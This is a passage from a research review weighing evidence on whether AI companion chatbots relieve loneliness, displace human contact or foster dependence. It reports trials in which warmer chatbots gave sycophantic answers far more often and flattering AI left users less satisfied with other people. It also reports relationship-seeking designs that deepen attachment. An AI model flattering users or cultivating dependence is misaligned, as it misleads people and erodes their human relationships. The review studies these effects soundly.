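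Derrick and colleagues first surveyed about 700 students, who said they turned to favourite programmes when lonely and felt less lonely while watching them. In the experiments that followed, students who had just written about a fight with someone close wrote more about their favourite programme than other students did, but not more about television in general. Thinking about a favourite programme also protected students from the drop in mood and self-esteem that usually follows a reminder of such a fight.

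These experiments measured feelings straight after a brief writing task, so they support claims only about the next few minutes. The participants were mostly students, who tend to have plenty of people around them. The experiments did not measure whether viewers saw their friends less or made fewer new ones. A surrogate that makes rejection hurt less could help someone recover and try again, or it could remove the discomfort that would have made them phone a friend, and the results fit both possibilities.

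Much of the later support for television surrogacy has come from Gabriel and her collaborators. In a closely related 2011 study, Jordan Troisi and Gabriel reported that writing about comfort food reduced loneliness after a reminder of conflict, at least among people who felt secure in their relationships. When Lay See Ong, Hans IJzerman and Angela Leung repeated the experiment in 2015 with larger samples in three countries, they failed to reproduce the main result. This makes small laboratory effects of this kind a weak basis for predictions, though it does not refute the television studies.

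### Compensatory internet use

In 2014 Daniel Kardefelt-Winther proposed compensatory internet use theory, the idea that people go online to make up for something missing offline. A teenager with no friends at school, for example, might spend every evening in an online game because the other players talk to him. Researchers had commonly treated heavy internet use as a disorder in its own right. Under the theory, his gaming is an understandable response to his situation, although it may still cause problems, for instance if he stops sleeping.

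According to the theory, predicting problems requires knowing how a person's traits and circumstances combine with a motive, such as escaping from worries or finding someone to talk to. If two people are equally lonely and use a chatbot equally often, the one who uses it to avoid a life that feels unbearable is at greater risk than the one who uses it to pass the time.

Yao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Connecting self-esteem to problematic AI chatbot use*, applied the theory to 563 people who had used AI chatbots. Those with lower self-esteem reported more problematic use, meaning an obsession with chatbots and time spent on them that damaged their health or social lives. Social anxiety, a wish to escape, and flow (the pleasant state of being absorbed in an activity) accounted statistically for part of this link. The original theory concentrates on what people want to escape, and Yao and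 colleagues argue that it neglects how enjoyable the compensation can be.

The survey measured everything at once, so cause and effect could be reversed, with compulsive chatbot use leading people to think less of themselves.

The theory is also difficult to prove wrong, because it can count a lonely woman's chatbot use as successful compensation if she feels better and as excessive compensation if she feels worse. Its one testable prediction is that people will use chatbots less when their offline lives improve. Researchers could test this by offering half of a group of lonely users a weekly visit or a place in a club, without mentioning chatbots, and measuring whether their chatbot use fell. If it did not, the habit would probably have become self-sustaining, as it does in addiction.

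### Relief or escalation?

For most people, the research on behavioural substitutes does not predict escalation. When it does happen, it may depend more on the person than on how bad the original habit was. In the 2023 interviews by Kim and colleagues, people who switched to a new addiction had gambled for longer than the others, but their gambling disorder had not been measurably more severe. They had suffered more as children than those who recovered from several addictions at the same time. Compared with people who did neither, they were more impulsive and found it harder to manage their emotions. Some of the people most drawn to an AI companion for comfort probably have the same difficulties.

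Relief is a safer prediction, but only in the short term. The surrogacy experiments randomly assigned people to conditions, so they are better evidence of cause than any of the gambling surveys, but they lasted less than an hour. The national study of drug users lasted three years, but it covered people who had given something up. Isolated people who download a companion usually have not, so the study provides little evidence about them.

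None of these studies gave isolated people a substitute for company and then counted their friends a year later. A trial that did this should also record why each person wants the companion. People who hope to practise for human company, are waiting for it or have given up on it might all feel better after the first week, but their later results could differ.

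## Does an AI companion relieve loneliness, and compared with what?

Fifteen minutes with an AI companion usually leaves people feeling less lonely immediately afterwards. Over two or three weeks, daily use has lowered loneliness no more than word games or a one-sentence journal did. In the trial that included the journal, only texting a fellow student made a lasting difference. None of these experiments selected people for being isolated, so they provide little direct evidence about isolated people, for whom the lesser-evil argument is strongest.

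Loneliness scores often fall during a study whatever people are doing, so an AI companion has to reduce them by more than that. How large its benefit looks depends on what the comparison group did instead. Most of the experiments used the UCLA Loneliness Scale, a questionnaire about feelings such as being left out or lacking companionship. The full scale has 20 items, and a common short version has three.

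### Compared with doing nothing

De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues (2024) made several of these comparisons in one experiment, reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. They randomly assigned 601 online workers, who were not screened for loneliness, to one of five ways of spending 15 minutes. Everyone answered the three-item scale before and after, and the table gives the average scores out of 100.

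| Activity | People | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, alone and without devices | 58 | 41.2 | 46.1 | +4.9 |
| YouTube | 37 | 31.9 | 28.8 | −3.1 |
| Chat with an AI companion | 54 | 33.5 | 26.8 | −6.8 |
| Chat with an AI they believed was a person | 32 | 42.7 | 32.8 | −9.9 |
| Chat with another participant | 46 | 38.4 | 31.3 | −7.1 |

The groups are small because about half of the recruits failed a question about the instructions, which many seem to have found confusing. Keeping those people in the analysis did not change the conclusions.

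The companion did 11.7 points better than doing nothing, but 4.9 of those points came from the group that did nothing becoming lonelier. Most people with a spare quarter of an hour would find something to do, so this comparison overstates the chatbot's benefit for them. It is fairer for a housebound person who has nothing to do in the evenings.

In a second experiment, people chatted with a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a control group only answered the loneliness questions once a day. Among the 314 people who completed the week of chats, average loneliness fell from 36.6 before each chat to 30.7 after it, a small effect of about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary between people). After chatting, they were about 5.5 points less lonely than the 362 people in the control group, but the difference was statistically significant on only four of the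 seven days. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23%) than the control group (14%), but including the dropouts gave similar results.

Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, compared a well-being app called Flourish with a waiting list among 486 students at three American colleges. Over six weeks loneliness fell in both groups, and only very slightly faster among those with the app (a standardised effect of −0.03). Even this difference may not be due to the chatbot's companionship, because the app also encourages users to do things with other people, such as complimenting someone, and the researchers suspect that this helped. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes the app and a third holds shares in it. Because they used a waiting list for comparison, the researchers also could not separate the effect of the app from the effect of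 getting something new and being asked about it.

### Compared with another activity

Loneliness fell both among people who used the companion and among those who watched YouTube. De Freitas and colleagues concluded that only the companion relieved loneliness, but the fall among YouTube viewers narrowly missed statistical significance in a group of only 37. The published figures imply that the companion did 3.7 points better than YouTube, with a margin of error of about 4.7 points either way, so there may have been no difference.

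A later experiment with 1,381 people gives better evidence that the companion's manner matters. Everyone talked for 15 minutes to a GPT-4 chatbot, but the chatbots had different instructions. The caring companion lowered loneliness by 8.7 points, and a formal assistant that offered no emotional responses lowered it by 2.1. A chatbot that would discuss only grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. Typing to a machine for 15 minutes therefore doesn't explain most of the caring companion's effect.

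When asked how far the chatbot had made them feel heard, people gave the companion 71 out of 100, the assistant 25 and the limited chatbot 12. De Freitas and colleagues think this feeling explains most of the relief. That is plausible, but people rated feeling heard and loneliness in the same sitting, so those who felt better may have rated the chatbot more generously. The psychologist Nicholas Epley, discussing newer research with Fortune (2026), doubts that chatbots give people the "sense of being known" that they get from a person. Both could be right, since someone can feel heard by a chatbot for 15 minutes without believing that it knows them.

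Asking people about loneliness before a chat might prompt them to report an improvement after it, so De Freitas and colleagues asked another 713 people only afterwards. Those who had talked to the companion had an average loneliness score of 25.6, compared with 36.9 for those given the limited chatbot. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), the version of the research published in the Journal of Consumer Research, also reports that distraction and talking about oneself do not explain the effect on their own.

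The results are less favourable over three weeks. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 American adults to chat with Replika or play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. They registered their hypotheses and analyses in advance, so they couldn't choose the most flattering result later, and checked daily use with time-stamped screenshots. Participants were 34 on average, and about six in ten were married, living with a partner or dating.

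At the end, the 78 people who had completed the chatbot task were no less lonely on the 20-item scale than the 77 who had played the games. The two groups also did not differ in social health, a measure of how satisfied people are with their relationships and place in the community. However, a trial of this size could reliably detect only differences of about 0.45 standard deviations or more, which is over twice the effect of a single chat in the week-long experiment. The trial makes a large benefit unlikely, but it could easily have missed a small one.

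One difference was that the chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect socially after one and two weeks, though not after three. The chatbot might have encouraged them to seek company. But the questions were about whether people wanted or needed someone to talk to, support or company "right now", and a person might also agree because the chatbot had left them wanting more.

Guingrich and Graziano also tested whether the chatbot was habit-forming by asking 65 people from each group four weeks later whether they had carried on. Of the word-game players, 62% had continued after the trial and 40% were still playing, compared with 22% and 9% for Replika. By this measure, the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. But continued use does not necessarily mean dependence, and the trial did not test whether stopping was distressing. The result is also less reassuring about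 people who download a companion because they are lonely than about people who try one because a researcher asks them to.

The trial is also a reason to be cautious about users' testimonials. People who saw Replika as more humanlike were much more likely to say it had helped their relationships, but their social health scores were no better than other users'.

### Compared with a person

In the 15-minute experiment, chatting with the AI companion lowered loneliness almost exactly as much as chatting with another participant. De Freitas and colleagues call the two "on par", but the margin of error is about 6.6 points either way, nearly as large as the effects. The human partner was also an easy standard to match, being a stranger paid to take part in the same study.

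Loneliness fell most among people who wrongly believed that the AI was a person, but this belief may not have caused the larger fall. Only 37% of those who were told they had a human partner believed it, and the researchers left out the rest. The remaining 32 people may have believed it because their conversations went unusually well.

Ruo-Ning Li, Elizabeth Dunn and colleagues at the University of British Columbia (UBC) ran a longer comparison, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). They gave each of 296 first-semester students one of three daily tasks for two weeks. Some texted a fellow first-year student they did not know. Others texted Sam, a chatbot designed to listen, validate feelings and check in on them like a caring friend. The rest wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Students completed the UCLA scale before the trial and on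 day 15.

Loneliness fell by about 9% among those who texted a student and by about 2% in each of the other groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students sent eight to ten messages a day to either kind of partner, and the chatbot, Sam, expressed more empathy than the human partners did, so neither effort nor a lack of warmth explains the difference. However, students expressed far less empathy towards Sam, and Li suspects that people need to give support as well as receive it to feel that they matter.

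Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, points out that most of these students were not very lonely to begin with. They were also surrounded by potential friends. Dunn accepts that AI companions might be more valuable to people with fewer social opportunities, such as some older adults.

De Freitas (2026) raises two further objections in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. The student pairs met briefly in person before they began texting, and it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. Either could have widened the gap between the human partner and the chatbot. These objections don't explain why Sam did no better than a journal, although a chatbot with no memory would poorly represent companions that have one.

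The human partners also offered the chance of a real friendship, which no chatbot could. Fisher's *The human advantage we're not leveraging* reports that 33% of students kept in touch with their partner after the trial and 37% exchanged contact details, while 14% kept talking to Sam. Fisher argues that the researchers deserve some of the credit, because they introduced the students and required them to keep writing. Few lonely people have anyone to do this for them. The trial shows that arranged human contact can work better than a chatbot, and a university or a town could arrange it cheaply. Without such an arrangement, a lonely person still has to choose between the chatbot and the journal, which did equally well.

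### Relief that fades by the next day

The short experiments and the longer trials mostly measure different things, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The experiments measure how people feel minutes after a chat, while the trials measure how lonely they are in general, often a day or more after their last chat.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that each chat lowers loneliness by 6 points and that half of the remaining relief wears off every three hours. Almost none is left a day later. Someone could chat daily for a year, feel better every time, and begin the last chat about as lonely as the first. Averaged over the whole day, they would be about 1 point less lonely than without the chats.

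The week-long experiment fits this pattern. If the relief had accumulated, people in the chatbot group should have begun each session less lonely than the control group, who only answered the questions. But the chatbot group's loneliness scores before chatting averaged 36.6 over the week, while the control group averaged between 33 and 37 on the second, third and fifth days. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, at least as fast in the control group. De Freitas now describes the relief as "acute rather than durable", and the abstract of the published paper refers to "momentary reductions", where the 2024 draft said that the companion "consistently reduces loneliness".

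The students' results are similar. After texting Sam, they reported less negative mood than students who had written in their journals, but these improvements did not lead to less loneliness by day 15. Speaking to 404 Media, Li compared the improvement in mood to feeling happy after eating candy.

The wording of the full scale also makes a lasting change harder to achieve. Its items include "There is no one I can turn to" and "No one really knows me well". A new friend gives a person a lasting reason to change their answers, but a pleasant chat with a chatbot gives them little reason to do so unless they count the chatbot as someone.

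Temporary relief can still be worth having, because an isolated person may value an easier evening even if the next one is just as hard. In the break-even rule, such relief slightly lowers *c*, the harm of a year with a companion as the main contact. It does not by itself raise *q*, the share of users who rebuild human contact, and none of these trials lasted long enough to measure *q*. Brief relief also resembles a fast nicotine spray more than a patch or a daily dose of methadone, because the user must keep coming back for more.

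### Volunteers and people who seek companions out

Trials that pay volunteers to chat with an AI companion may underestimate how much it helps people who download one because they have nobody to talk to. The main reason is that most volunteers have little loneliness to relieve. The e-cigarette trial by Hajek and colleagues would have had the same problem if it had recruited a random sample of adults, most of whom did not smoke.

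Averages can also hide a benefit to a minority. Suppose a companion lowers loneliness by half a standard deviation in one volunteer in five and does nothing for the rest. The average effect is then 0.1 standard deviations. A trial would need about 1,600 people in each group to detect that reliably, and Guingrich and Graziano had fewer than 80.

Volunteers also get a companion that somebody else has chosen, whereas people who seek one out can choose its personality and talk to it for as long as they like. The UBC researchers instructed Sam not to press students for personal details. Fisher doubts that the results apply to commercial companions, which may be designed to create stronger attachment. The experiments also used older models, including GPT-3 in the 15-minute comparison with YouTube and GPT-4o mini in the student trial, and newer models may be better companions.

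Other features of the trials could make companions look better than they are. Participants usually know what the researchers hope to find. In the week-long experiment, a third group only imagined using the chatbot and predicted that each chat would lower their loneliness by 4.4 points, compared with an actual fall of 5.9 among those who used it. Some of that fall could therefore come from people reporting what they expected to feel, though experiments comparing different chatbots make it unlikely that expectation explains all of it. Novelty may also have helped, since loneliness fell most during the first day's chat.

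The experimental companions were also safer than many on the market. De Freitas and colleagues limited sessions to 15 minutes, and they had no subscription to sell and no reason to make users feel guilty for leaving. A commercial companion can take up a whole evening, and a study of two or three weeks may be too short to show how it affects friendships.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* that trials which introduce people to AI can only show its effect on new adopters. They therefore paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and blocked access through the browser. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the two-week group, which also reported seeing more people in person. Two weeks after the break ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations. People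 who had been using ChatGPT for longer benefited more from stopping, but those who used it for more hours a day did not.

These effects are small, and participants knew whether they had given up AI for a day or a fortnight. More of the one-day group dropped out (26%, compared with 14%), but a reanalysis that allowed for this gave similar results. The bigger problem is that participants made little use of ChatGPT for company. About four in five had used AI for social purposes at some point, but 84% used it most often for productivity, and only 3% of the conversations the researchers collected were about relationships and personal reflection. Perhaps some participants were less lonely because they asked relatives or colleagues for help instead, which people without relatives or colleagues could not do. The trial also admitted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably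 excluded those most attached to it.

Older adults are among the people Dunn had in mind, and a few trials have tested conversational AI with them. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* pooled three trials that measured loneliness, with 190 participants. The best estimate was a fall in loneliness of 0.67 standard deviations, larger than in any of the studies of younger people. But the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 2.57 to a rise of 1.23, so the trials are compatible with anything from a very large benefit to serious harm.

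## Does regular use crowd out people or deepen reliance?

Regular ChatGPT users who gave up AI for two weeks saw more people in person, which is good evidence that AI can crowd out human contact. But most of them used it for tasks rather than company. For companionship, researchers have found only that heavier users see less of other people, perhaps partly because people with little company turn to chatbots. The evidence on reliance is firmer. In two trials, people who spent a month talking to an AI about personal matters became more inclined to do so in future.

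Lonely people probably use chatbots more, so comparing heavy and light users could mislead. Something similar happened with methadone in Edinburgh, where the result reversed when researchers compared the same people at different times. The most reliable evidence on AI comes from trials that randomly assigned people a type of chatbot or a length of time without one.

### A month of daily chats with ChatGPT

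In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers were from MIT and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use.

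The assigned voice and topic made no significant difference to these outcomes. (An early version of the paper reported some differences, but the revised version does not.) However, people who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The second result compares different people, and nobody assigned them their extra minutes, so confounding by indication could produce it. If a man's closest friends go away halfway through the month, he may chat more and end the month lonelier even though the chatbot has done him no harm. Adjusting for his loneliness at the start would not remove this confounding, because his friends left afterwards.

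The first result offers only limited reassurance. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one is better or worse than using none. The required conversations also took only five minutes a day, or about two hours and twenty minutes over four weeks, which is too little to displace much time with friends. A heavy user of a companion app might spend that long in one evening.

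Short conversations can still change where people look for support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports another outcome from the same trial, in which researchers asked participants at the start and end whether they would rather confide in a person or an AI about their problems.

| Assigned topic | Change in preference for a human | Change in preference for an AI |
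|---|---|---|
| Personal | −10.3% | +11.6% |
| Open-ended | −5.4% | +9.5% |
| Non-personal | little change | little change |

Since the researchers assigned the topics at random, the conversations probably caused the difference between the groups. Shi and colleagues think that people found the AI better at emotional support than they had expected, and so became more likely to choose it again. They also argue that many people find this support without looking for it. A worker asks for help with a tense email, for example, and ends up complaining about the colleague who will receive it.

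A changed preference is not necessarily a harm. Someone who learns that a chatbot is useful at three in the morning may reasonably prefer it at that hour. The preference becomes displacement if they stop phoning the friend they used to confide in, but the trial measured only preferences, not whom people went to. Fang and colleagues found no significant effect of topic on socialising, so any such change within the month was probably small.

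### Warmer and cooler chatbots

Unlike the ChatGPT in this trial, many commercial companions behave as though they want a relationship. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of this behaviour. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal activity to push its replies in a chosen direction. At the warmest of five settings (+1), the AI joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed an interest in the relationship. At the coldest (−1), it was formal and distant. The middle setting (0) left the model unchanged.

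The trial included 2,028 British adults, chosen to match the population in age, sex and race. Each talked to one version of the AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers also decided at random whether people discussed emotional topics or government policy, and whether the AI remembered earlier conversations.

Kirk and colleagues borrowed a distinction from addiction research between liking something (enjoying it) and wanting it (feeling driven to seek it). The two usually rise and fall together, but in addiction wanting may increase while liking declines. The table shows the average difference between the two warm settings and the two cold ones, in points on 0–100 scales.

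| Rating | Warm minus cold |
|---|---|
| The AI was engaging | +7.4 |
| The AI was likeable | +5.4 |
| The AI was helpful | +0.2 |
| The AI understood me | +10.3 |
| I am sad that this week's conversations are over | +6.0 |
| Reliance on the AI for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| I will seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |

All of these differences except helpfulness were statistically significant. People rated the warm AI 11 points more engaging than the cold one in the first conversation but only 4 points more in the twentieth, partly because some tired of the warm AI and partly because others grew to like the cold one. People also felt less understood as the weeks passed, especially by the warm AI. Yet they became sadder at the end of each week, and this sadness rose faster with the warm AI. Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a divergence between how much people liked the AI and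 how much they wanted it.

This interpretation may overstate how steadily attachment grew. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access to the AI. They could have been sad about losing it without having wanted it more each week.

By their own ratings, 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. That figure is hard to interpret, because about a quarter would have shown this pattern if both ratings had moved up or down at random. The difference between the randomised groups is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warm AI instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the warm AI also discussed emotional topics instead of policy, there was one more for every 11.

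The topic of conversation affected reliance more than warmth did. People who discussed emotional matters scored 8.6 points higher on reliance than those who debated policy, and the gap widened over the month. They also became 7.5 points more likely to say they would seek AI companionship in future. This agrees with the change in preferences that Shi and colleagues report.

The warm AI had no discernible effect on emotional health (depression, anxiety and general well-being) or social health (loneliness and contact with family and friends). For social health, the best estimate was an improvement of 0.04 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a decline of 0.02 to an improvement of 0.10. At this level of use, then, a warmer manner did not noticeably crowd out other people or bring users closer to them.

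Participants who discussed emotional topics finished with slightly worse emotional health than those who debated policy, by 0.06 standard deviations. The difference may reflect a benefit from debating policy rather than harm from discussing emotional topics. Compared with a separate sample of people who had talked to the AI only once, the emotional-topics group did no worse and the policy group did somewhat better, though this comparison was not randomised.

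### Would a less intense companion create less attachment?

A company that makes a very affectionate companion less warm to limit attachment could increase it instead. Kirk and colleagues found that attachment peaked at a moderate warmth setting (+0.5), as did how engaging people found the AI and how much they wanted AI companionship in future. The warmest setting (+1) put some people off.

To reduce attachment, the company would have to make its companion less relationship-seeking than an ordinary assistant. Kirk and colleagues scored 100 AI models released from 2023 to 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found that it increased each year. The typical 2025 model was equivalent to a setting of about +0.28, already closer to the peak than to neutral.

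On the measures in this trial, a cooler companion would be only slightly worse for users. People found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones, and their health was no worse. The main drawback was that their mood right after a conversation was 2.5 points out of 100 lower than with a warm AI, though this difference faded over the month. At the end of the trial, participants could choose to say goodbye to the AI. Of those who did so at the coldest setting, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% at the other settings. A mildly cool manner may therefore be better than a very cold one.

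Unlike trial participants, who have to keep the chatbot they are assigned, customers can leave. The warm AI's advantage was largest in the first conversation, so a less warm companion might lose many users before they got used to it, much as buprenorphine loses patients who would have stayed on methadone.

The trial also kept the length of conversations roughly constant, so its results apply to companions that are less intense because they are cooler, not because people use them for fewer hours. A warm chatbot with a daily time limit might produce more or less attachment than a cool one without a limit.

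### Flattery and satisfaction with other people

Warmer models tend to give more sycophantic answers, which match what users want to hear. On standard tests, Kirk and colleagues' model gave such answers 37% of the time at a very cold setting and 89% at a very warm one.

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) studied flattering AI in five experiments with 3,075 people in total (*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*). One experiment followed a sample representative of the US population for three weeks. By the end, people who talked to a flattering AI were nearly as likely to take personal problems to it as to close friends and family, and they were less satisfied with their interactions with other people. When participants could choose between styles of AI, most of them preferred the flattering one because it made them feel most understood, even though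 they did not think its advice was better.

Even an AI that takes up little of a person's time can therefore compete with their friends by making them seem less rewarding. But lower satisfaction doesn't necessarily mean less contact. A woman who finds her sister less sympathetic than her chatbot may still see her sister every Sunday, and three weeks is a short time for that to change.

### Two weeks without AI

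The best evidence of displacement comes from asking existing users to stop using AI. In the trial by Zhao and colleagues, loneliness fell slightly more among ChatGPT users who gave up AI assistants for 14 days than among those who stopped for one day. The difference was 0.10 standard deviations, or 0.16 two weeks after the break ended. The table shows what happened to their social lives and work during the 14 days, also in standard deviations.

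| Outcome | 14 days minus 1 day | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | Yes |
| Social interactions each day | +0.15 | Yes |
| Support from other people | +0.10 | Yes |
| Satisfaction with social interactions | +0.14 | No, narrowly |
| Time spent socialising each day | +0.13 | No |
| Time spent working each day | −0.05 | No |

The daily gaps in social interactions and in time spent socialising both widened over the fortnight. More contact did not come at the expense of work.

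Confounding by indication cannot explain these results, because the researchers randomly assigned who stopped for longer and measured each person's change from baseline. Participants knew how long they had to abstain and reported their own social lives, so some may have described the changes they expected. But if they had been giving favourable answers, they would probably also have reported better mood and well-being, and neither improved significantly.

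About 42% of participants' written answers described little or no change in their social lives, another 42% described an improvement, and 9% said things had got worse or were mixed. The answers also suggest how the change came about. In about 8%, people said they had turned to others for something they would normally have asked an AI, such as asking a relative for a recipe. About 9% mentioned more free time or fewer distractions.

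AI might reduce contact by using up time or by removing reasons to ask people for help. The heaviest daily users did not gain the most from stopping, as they should have if time were the main cause. People who had been using ChatGPT for longer gained more, which fits better with a habit of asking AI before asking people.

The lasting fall in loneliness may have come from continuing to use AI less as well as from new social habits. Two weeks after the trial, the 14-day group said they were still using AI less than the one-day group. Usage records did not show a significant difference, but only about half of the original participants supplied them.

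Most importantly, the people in this trial used AI mainly for tasks, not company. The trial shows that everyday use of a general assistant displaces some human contact. An AI companion might displace more, since it meets the same want as a friend does. It might displace less for an isolated person, such as a housebound man, who may have nobody to spend time with even if he stops using it.

### A year of loneliness and chatbot use

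Folk and Dunn (2026), in *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, followed more than 2,000 adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia for 12 months without intervening (further details in Hedrih, 2026, *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*). Participants answered a survey every four months, and each time 26% to 30% had used chatbots socially. Social use included seeking company, having regular social conversations, or asking for advice about life decisions.

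The study found that people who felt more emotionally isolated tended to use chatbots more four months later, and that people who used chatbots more tended to feel more isolated four months later. On a broader measure of social connection, people who felt less connected later used chatbots more, but greater use did not predict a significant loss of connection.

In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that a general sense of connection is more stable than a feeling of isolation, so a chatbot is less likely to change it. The harmful effect may also not be robust, since it appeared on a single question but not on the broader scale. Folk and Dunn call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

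The link from loneliness to chatbot use appeared on both measures, so it is the stronger result. It is also direct evidence that confounding by indication affects simple comparisons of users with non-users.

Following the same people over time helps with this problem. Dunn describes the results in within-person terms, as what happens when people become lonelier or increase their use. To the extent that the analysis isolates such changes, a lifelong trait such as shyness cannot explain the results, but a change that affects both chatbot use and loneliness still could. For example, a woman whose group of friends slowly drifts apart may use a chatbot more in the summer and feel more isolated by the autumn, both because she is losing her friends.

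Folk and Dunn asked about major events, including moving house, breakups, new relationships and becoming a parent. These did not predict greater chatbot use, so they are an unlikely explanation. But slower losses, such as a fading friendship or a worsening illness, are harder to capture in a list of events. Fewer than half of participants (979 of 2,149) completed all four surveys, and people whose lives were changing most may have been the most likely to miss one.

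### Companion users on Character.AI

Most participants in these studies did not use AI mainly for company. The survey of 1,131 Character.AI users that prompted the "junk food" comparison is more relevant to the question. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues reported it in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, a 2025 preprint that Nature Human Behaviour published in 2026.

Overall, people who used chatbots more intensively reported slightly higher well-being. But people who used them mainly for companionship scored about half a standard deviation lower on well-being than other users. This gap was wider among people who chatted intensively and among those who confided more in the chatbot.

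People with smaller networks of family and friends confided more and were more likely to give companionship as their main purpose. The difference in purpose was modest, at about 3 percentage points per standard deviation in network size.

Confounding by indication could explain all of these results, because the survey compared different people at a single point in time. Someone who is unhappy and has few friends has more reason to seek company from an AI companion and more troubles to confide in it.

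The preprint found no evidence that having few friends mattered either less or more to people who used companions for company. It should matter less if companions were a good replacement for missing friends, and more if they were especially bad for isolated people. But only about 130 participants gave companionship as their main purpose, so the survey could easily have missed a difference.

*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) resurveyed Character.AI users after an average of 12 months. Of 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second. Most of the others had left the recruitment platform, which is less worrying than if they had dropped out because of their chatbot use. But those who returned had reported lower well-being and less intensive use at the start, so they were not typical of the original sample.

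People who used the chatbot intensively in the first year tended to still do so a year later, and intensive users at that point had lower well-being. Intensity of use in the first year did not directly predict well-being in the second once the researchers controlled for earlier well-being and current use.

This could mean that a chatbot does harm only while people keep using it, or that people use one when they are unhappy. Controlling for earlier well-being removes some of the lasting differences between people, but with only two surveys, the analysis still mostly compares one person with another.

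Evidence that companions displace people has the same weakness, because the researchers asked about in-person contact only in the second survey. A one-standard-deviation difference in how intensively people used chatbots went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with other people. Time with other people in turn went with higher well-being, by about 0.15. Multiplying the two gives the part of the link between chatbot use and well-being that runs through human contact:

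−0.17 × 0.15 ≈ −0.025

Zhang and colleagues conclude that lower human contact mainly explains the link, but their figures support a weaker claim. Taken at face value, human contact accounts for about 30% of the link. The rest was −0.06, more than twice as large as the part that runs through human contact. It was not statistically significant, but that does not show that it is zero. The survey also measured chatbot use and human contact at the same time, so low human contact may lead people to use chatbots, rather than the reverse.

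The study also suggests that reliance deepens in people who keep using chatbots. Those who used them intensively at the start later used them more for companionship and confided in them more, even after accounting for how much they already did so. Among the 331 people still using chatbots, the number who described them in terms of companionship rose from 173 to 217. But 108 people, about a quarter of those who answered both surveys, had stopped, so counting only those who stayed will make deepening attachment look more common than it is.

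For companion users, the evidence for displacement is still only correlational. Researchers could test it directly by repeating the trial by Zhao and colleagues with people who use a chatbot mainly for company, and recording how many people they see. After the companion is taken away, participants should start to see more people if it was crowding them out, but about as many as before if it was filling time that would otherwise be empty.

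### When a chatbot leads to human contact

Some uses of AI may increase human contact. In an experiment by Maheshka, Folk and Dunn, described by the Association for Psychological Science, participants thought of a difficult conversation they needed to have. Half used an AI to prepare for it, and the other half talked to an AI about something irrelevant. Those who had prepared were more likely to have the conversation. The AI's encouraging manner made no difference to how they rated the real conversation, so it did not seem to set them up for disappointment.

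In economic terms, the chatbot was a complement to human company in this experiment. Dunn thinks it helped mainly by getting people to work out how to begin. That would be useful to someone who has fallen out with a brother and doesn't know what to write to him, but less useful to someone with no one to write to. Everyone in the experiment already had a person in mind.

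## Is this reliance like drug dependence, and what happens when it ends?

Some people who use AI companions describe signs of addiction, including constant preoccupation, failed attempts to stop, and distress when they can't use the chatbot. But people who love someone, or have just lost someone, would describe many of the same things, and the usual questionnaires don't reliably distinguish addiction from love or grief. Companies have changed or closed companions several times, and some users who were attached to them grieved. The evidence comes mostly from online forums, so it doesn't show how many users suffered or whether their distress resembled drug withdrawal.

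### The signs of addiction in chatbot users

Many researchers identify behavioural addiction by six signs that the psychologist Mark Griffiths proposed. The person thinks about the activity constantly, uses it to change their mood, needs more and more of it for the same effect (tolerance), feels bad without it (withdrawal), lets it interfere with the rest of life, and returns to it after trying to cut down.

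*The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, by Karen Shen and colleagues, looked for signs like these in 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot addiction. The table covers the 197 entries that mentioned a symptom, and the 58 of these in which the chatbot was mainly a companion. The last column gives an ordinary experience of love or grief that could look the same.

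| Sign | All entries | Companion entries | Similar experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preoccupation | 55% | 47% | Thinking about a partner all day |
| Interference with other activities | 32% | 33% | Neglecting friends in a new romance |
| Failure to cut down | 23% | 22% | Going back to a former partner |
| Withdrawal | 19% | 22% | Missing someone |
| Change of mood | 14% | 19% | Turning to a friend for comfort |

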